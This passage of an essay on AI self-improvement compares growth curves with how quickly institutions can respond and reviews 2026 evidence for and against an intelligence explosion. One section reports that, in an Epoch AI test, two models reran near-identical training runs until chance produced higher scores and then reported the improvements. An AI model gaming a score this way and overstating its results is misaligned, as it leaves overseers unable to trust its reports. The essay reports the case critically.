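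If the index curved upwards for several years, progress would be speeding up on this scale, and forecasts for the next year or two should take that into account. The curve wouldn't reveal the feedback exponent, because its shape depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. It also wouldn't show whether the acceleration was lasting or temporary.

The series can count against a particular date much sooner than it can support one. Suppose a forecaster predicts that capability will follow a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the end of 2030, and that the index, like a chess rating, rises with the logarithm of capability. The index's growth rate must then be inversely proportional to the time left. If the index is rising by 14 points a year at the end of 2026, it must be rising by 28 a year at the end of 2028 and 56 a year at the end of 2029. If it were still rising by only 14 points a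 year at the end of 2028, that would refute the forecast two years before its date.

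## Calculating how steep growth can become without a singularity

Finite progress can become too fast for a parliament to follow while a team that can react within a week still keeps up, so the speed that counts as too fast depends on who has to follow it.

### Too steep for whom

How steep a graph looks doesn't show how fast the quantity is growing. If the time axis is scaled to fit, a quantity that doubles every week for 52 weeks has the same curve as one that doubles every century for 52 centuries. On ordinary axes, the curve is almost flat for most of its length and then shoots upwards, because half of the rise comes in the last doubling. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same height, it is a straight line.

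A more useful test is whether the level doubles in less time than a person or institution needs to respond. If it does, growth is *effectively vertical* for them. Suppose a security team needs a week to fix a serious flaw, a government department sets its budget once a year, and a legislature needs a two-year session to pass a law. If A doubles every three months, it rises sixteenfold within one budget year. This growth is effectively vertical for the department and the legislature, but not for the security team.

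### When a hyperbola outruns its audience

Under the law dA/dt = kA^p, with p above 1, the growth rate is 1/((p − 1)s) when a time s remains before the blow-up date. A quantity growing at a steady rate g doubles in a time ln 2/g, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so

doubling time ≈ 0.69(p − 1)s.

This is the doubling time at the current growth rate. The next doubling takes less time because the rate keeps rising. For p = 2 it takes 0.5s instead of 0.69s, and for p = 1.2 it takes 0.13s instead of 0.14s.

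The table uses the formula to find how long before the blow-up date growth becomes effectively vertical.

| Response time | p = 2 | p = 1.2 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.4 weeks | 7.2 weeks | 14 weeks |
| One year | 1.4 years | 7.2 years | 14 years |
| Two years | 2.9 years | 14 years | 29 years |

A forecast that A will blow up at the start of 2035 with p = 1.2 therefore implies that A will outpace annual budgets from late 2027. People can check this implication, which involves no infinity, seven years before the predicted blow-up.

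Now suppose that something prevents A from doubling in less than a week. With p = 2, A stops following the hyperbola about 1.4 weeks before the blow-up date. By then it has risen 36-fold (52/1.44) from its level a year before that date. With p = 1.2, A stops following the hyperbola about 7 weeks before the date, after rising about 19,500-fold ((52/7.21)^5) from its level a year before. The weaker feedback gives the larger rise because, a year before the blow-up date, A is growing five times as fast with p = 1.2 as with p = 2.

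From then on, A doubles every week. On the original blow-up date, A is about 98 times its level a year earlier if p is 2, and about 2.9 million times if p is 1.2.

### Fifty-two doublings in a year

If A doubled every week for a year, it would grow by a factor of 2^52, or about 4.5 quadrillion. This is ordinary exponential growth, with no singularity.

Some physical quantities grow this much in far less time. A gut bacterium with plenty of food can divide every 20 minutes. From a single cell weighing a trillionth of a gram, 52 doublings produce 4.5 kilograms of bacteria in about 17 hours. In a nuclear bomb, the number of atoms splitting can double 52 times within a microsecond. Both processes start very small and have a stock of food or fuel ready.

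AI hardware starts from a substantial base, which leaves less room for doubling. If a million one-kilogram AI chips doubled in number 52 times, they would weigh about 6% as much as the Moon. Electricity use is similarly limited, since 53 doublings would take data centres from their present consumption to the whole output of the Sun. A company can copy a model's files quickly, but every running copy needs its own chips and power.

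Software efficiency is the best candidate for a year of weekly doublings, because better algorithms need no extra matter. Those 52 doublings would cut a training run of 10^26 operations to about 22 billion, which a phone can perform in a fraction of a second. No known law rules this out, but nobody has given a good reason to expect it. Ten weekly doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, would be much more plausible and still too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

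### Ten years of progress in one

Progress can also become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of its curve. Ord supposes that human researchers alone would produce the trajectory A(t), and that AI assistance turns it into A(10t), so that each year brings a decade of progress. A straight-line trajectory would become ten times as steep but stay straight. In general, the speed is multiplied by 10, the second derivative by 100 and the nth derivative by 10^n, but any derivative that was finite before stays finite.

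This way of describing steepness has an advantage over doubling times because it doesn't depend on the scale. For example, ten years of chess progress is still ten years whether one counts strength or Elo points.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. If that growth became ten times faster, effective compute would double every 11 days and grow ten-billion-fold in a year. By their reckoning, where people can run one AI system today, they could then run more copies of it than there are human beings.

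AI research alone couldn't deliver all of this, however, because the tenfold yearly growth includes rising investment in hardware, and nobody could fit ten years of factory-building into one. The software part of the estimate is a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Ten years of those gains in a single year would make software about 59,000 times as efficient, with a doubling every 23 days. This is effectively vertical for anybody who plans by the year, and it needs no acceleration after the initial speed-up.

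### What weekly doublings would require

Going from a doubling every 3.6 months to one every week requires a speed-up of about sixteenfold. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the steps that it didn't speed up could make up at most 6% of the time each improvement takes today. A good place to start when judging whether such growth is possible is the slowest step in the research, whether that is a training run, a delivery of chips or a human decision.

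Long feedback loops make the requirement even harder to meet. If one round takes 90 days, as a leading training run did in early 2025, A has to grow about 7,400-fold per round to average a doubling a week. With less growth per round, the rounds have to shrink to weeks or days.

Experiments must speed up too. If each doubling took as many experiments as it does now, the same chips would have to run sixteen times as many each week. Companies would need experiments that use less compute, better guesses about which ones to run, or many more chips. Finally, there must be enough room for growth below the ceiling, and the only available estimates of that room are largely guesswork.

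### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size of a burst driven by software alone in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, and it holds computing power constant. Three uncertain numbers determine most of the result:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| How much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times |
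| The ratio λ/β, which must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Efficiency gains left before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |

Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations from these ranges and estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These are years of total AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied only half of that progress, so software alone would have to make six years of progress at its own recent rate to produce three years of total progress.

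At a baseline of tenfold growth a year, fitting three years of progress into one would mean doubling effective compute about every five weeks, and fitting ten years into one would mean doubling it every 11 days. Either rate would be effectively vertical for a government department, but not for a team that could respond in a week. The assumed ceiling also limits how long growth can last. It leaves room for six to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings, so weekly doublings would reach it in 20 weeks at the low end and about a year at the high end.

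Davidson got the figures for this ceiling by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain, and he calls them especially speculative. In a comment below the article, he agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also include lower ceilings, which would make smaller explosions more likely too.

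Evidence from 2026 is mostly about how close we are to the start of rapid growth. GovAI's research summary *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI today, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions. In the full paper of the same title (2026), Alan Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most of this work within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also recommend a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Regulators could set this as a minimum doubling time, based on how quickly they can respond.

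### Why the burst may not come

Explosive progress requires AI to find better methods, as well as to write code for methods that people have already found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new post-training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that technique too recently for either model to have learned about it, and the models had no internet access.

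On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results, because they had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. A company that used such models as researchers would have to check all their work, and the checking would become a slow step in the loop.

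Two newer models didn't match the human paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper during training, so carrying out a good idea was also difficult. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar shortfall on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models tested met the standard expected of an employee, although two of them lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

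Epoch AI's test covers one invention, which was a published success. Most human researchers with the same budget probably wouldn't have found it either, so the test doesn't show how AI compares with an average researcher. But it is good evidence that models of mid-2026 couldn't reliably produce the kind of advance that a fast burst would need every few weeks. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have, so the result may not hold for long.

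Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that even full automation wouldn't currently make the feedback loop self-sustaining. Naam calculates from the best data available that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. If this means that each unit of progress leads to only a tenth to a fifth of a unit more, all the later rounds together add between 11% and 25% to the original gain, so the loop increases progress but can't produce runaway growth.

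The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, summarizes its main reasons in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026): AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and steady progress takes exponentially more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with research spending and found that progress had accelerated, but that each further unit of it cost more than the last.

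Part of the reason is that AI research has already used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

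The effect of these frictions depends on how quickly returns fall. In a second article for Princeton CITP, Felten considers a machine whose speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If its intelligence starts at 2.72, it improves at one unit a year. After a century, its intelligence is about 500, but it improves at only 6.2 units a year. The machine has been improving itself the whole time, yet the graph of its intelligence is still nearly a straight line. Felten finds such returns plausible because of the pattern in computer chess, though that pattern depends partly on measuring skill with Elo ratings.

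### What the other side answers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems within a few years. In both fields, people can check results automatically and let AI practise thousands of times. Patel predicts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that systems good at AI research will make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, so this is roughly a sixfold speed-up, well below Ord's tenfold example and within Davidson and Houlden's range.

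A critic objected that most of the work is choosing a measure that AI can't exploit and finding data to improve it. Patel replied that several good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel and a Princeton student also compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering and artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI might learn to do it too.

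The answer about data is the better of the two. Epoch AI's test also had a clear numerical score, and the models exploited chance variation in it instead of finding a good method. Checkable results make practice possible, but someone still has to make sure the score measures real progress.

Some evidence from inside a company also supports Patel's side. In November METR assessed how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If software had previously supplied half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, AI assistance alone would have made software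 progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is already within the range they gave for full automation.

The estimate warrants caution because Anthropic commissioned the report, the scores come from Anthropic's internal index, and the company removed what METR considered the most useful evidence from the published version. A single doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the pace will double again. Still, the estimate weakens Naam's argument, made two months earlier, that there was no sign of acceleration.

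The two sides also disagree about how far the loop is from sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity rises 9% per index point, where 15% is necessary, so the loop would need to become only about 1.7 times as strong. Naam estimates 5 to 10 times. Both calculations rest on little data, and Naam asks for better measurements. Naam also expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, so the two sides disagree about whether a runaway will occur, not about whether institutions will struggle to keep up.

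### Software can race ahead of the economy

A rapid increase in software capability needn't produce a similar increase in economic output. Food, housing and transport depend on much besides computing, and people may not want a thousand times as much computing just because it is a thousand times cheaper. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) republishes a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The book had taken six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as it would have taken by steamship a century earlier, while anyone with an internet connection could download many other books in minutes.

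According to Quiggin, the effect of cheaper computing on the economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how strongly purchases respond to a fall in price. If the elasticity is exactly 1, computing keeps a constant share of spending, as it roughly has for decades. If it is above 1, computing's share of the economy grows as computing gets cheaper, and if it is below 1, that share shrinks.

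A standard formula from economics shows how sharp this boundary is. Suppose that computing starts with 5% of the economy, that its effective quantity rises by a factor x, and that everything else stays fixed. Output then rises by the factor

[0.95 + 0.05x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ measures how easily computing can replace other inputs. Here σ = 1 is the boundary at which computing's share stays constant, and the formula becomes x^0.05. The table sets x at 59,000, the gain from ten years of software progress in one.

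| σ | Change in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 5% |
| 1 | up 73% |
| 2 | up about 170-fold |

The same burst in software could therefore have almost no visible effect on the economic statistics, or it could dominate them. The top figure would hardly change even if x were infinite, because at σ = 0.5 the other 95% of the economy limits output. The lower two figures also assume that businesses could use all this computing within a year, which is very optimistic.

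Faster growth in output would also need a physical feedback loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes one based on chips. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a skilled office worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. The profits would pay for more chips, and AI workers would help build them. But the price of that work would fall as chips multiplied, and new factories take years to build, so this loop would run much more slowly than a software-only loop.

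The elasticity could change over time. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still require people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Each task that AI took over would leave less of the economy to limit the rest, but automating physical tasks would first require somebody to build the machines.
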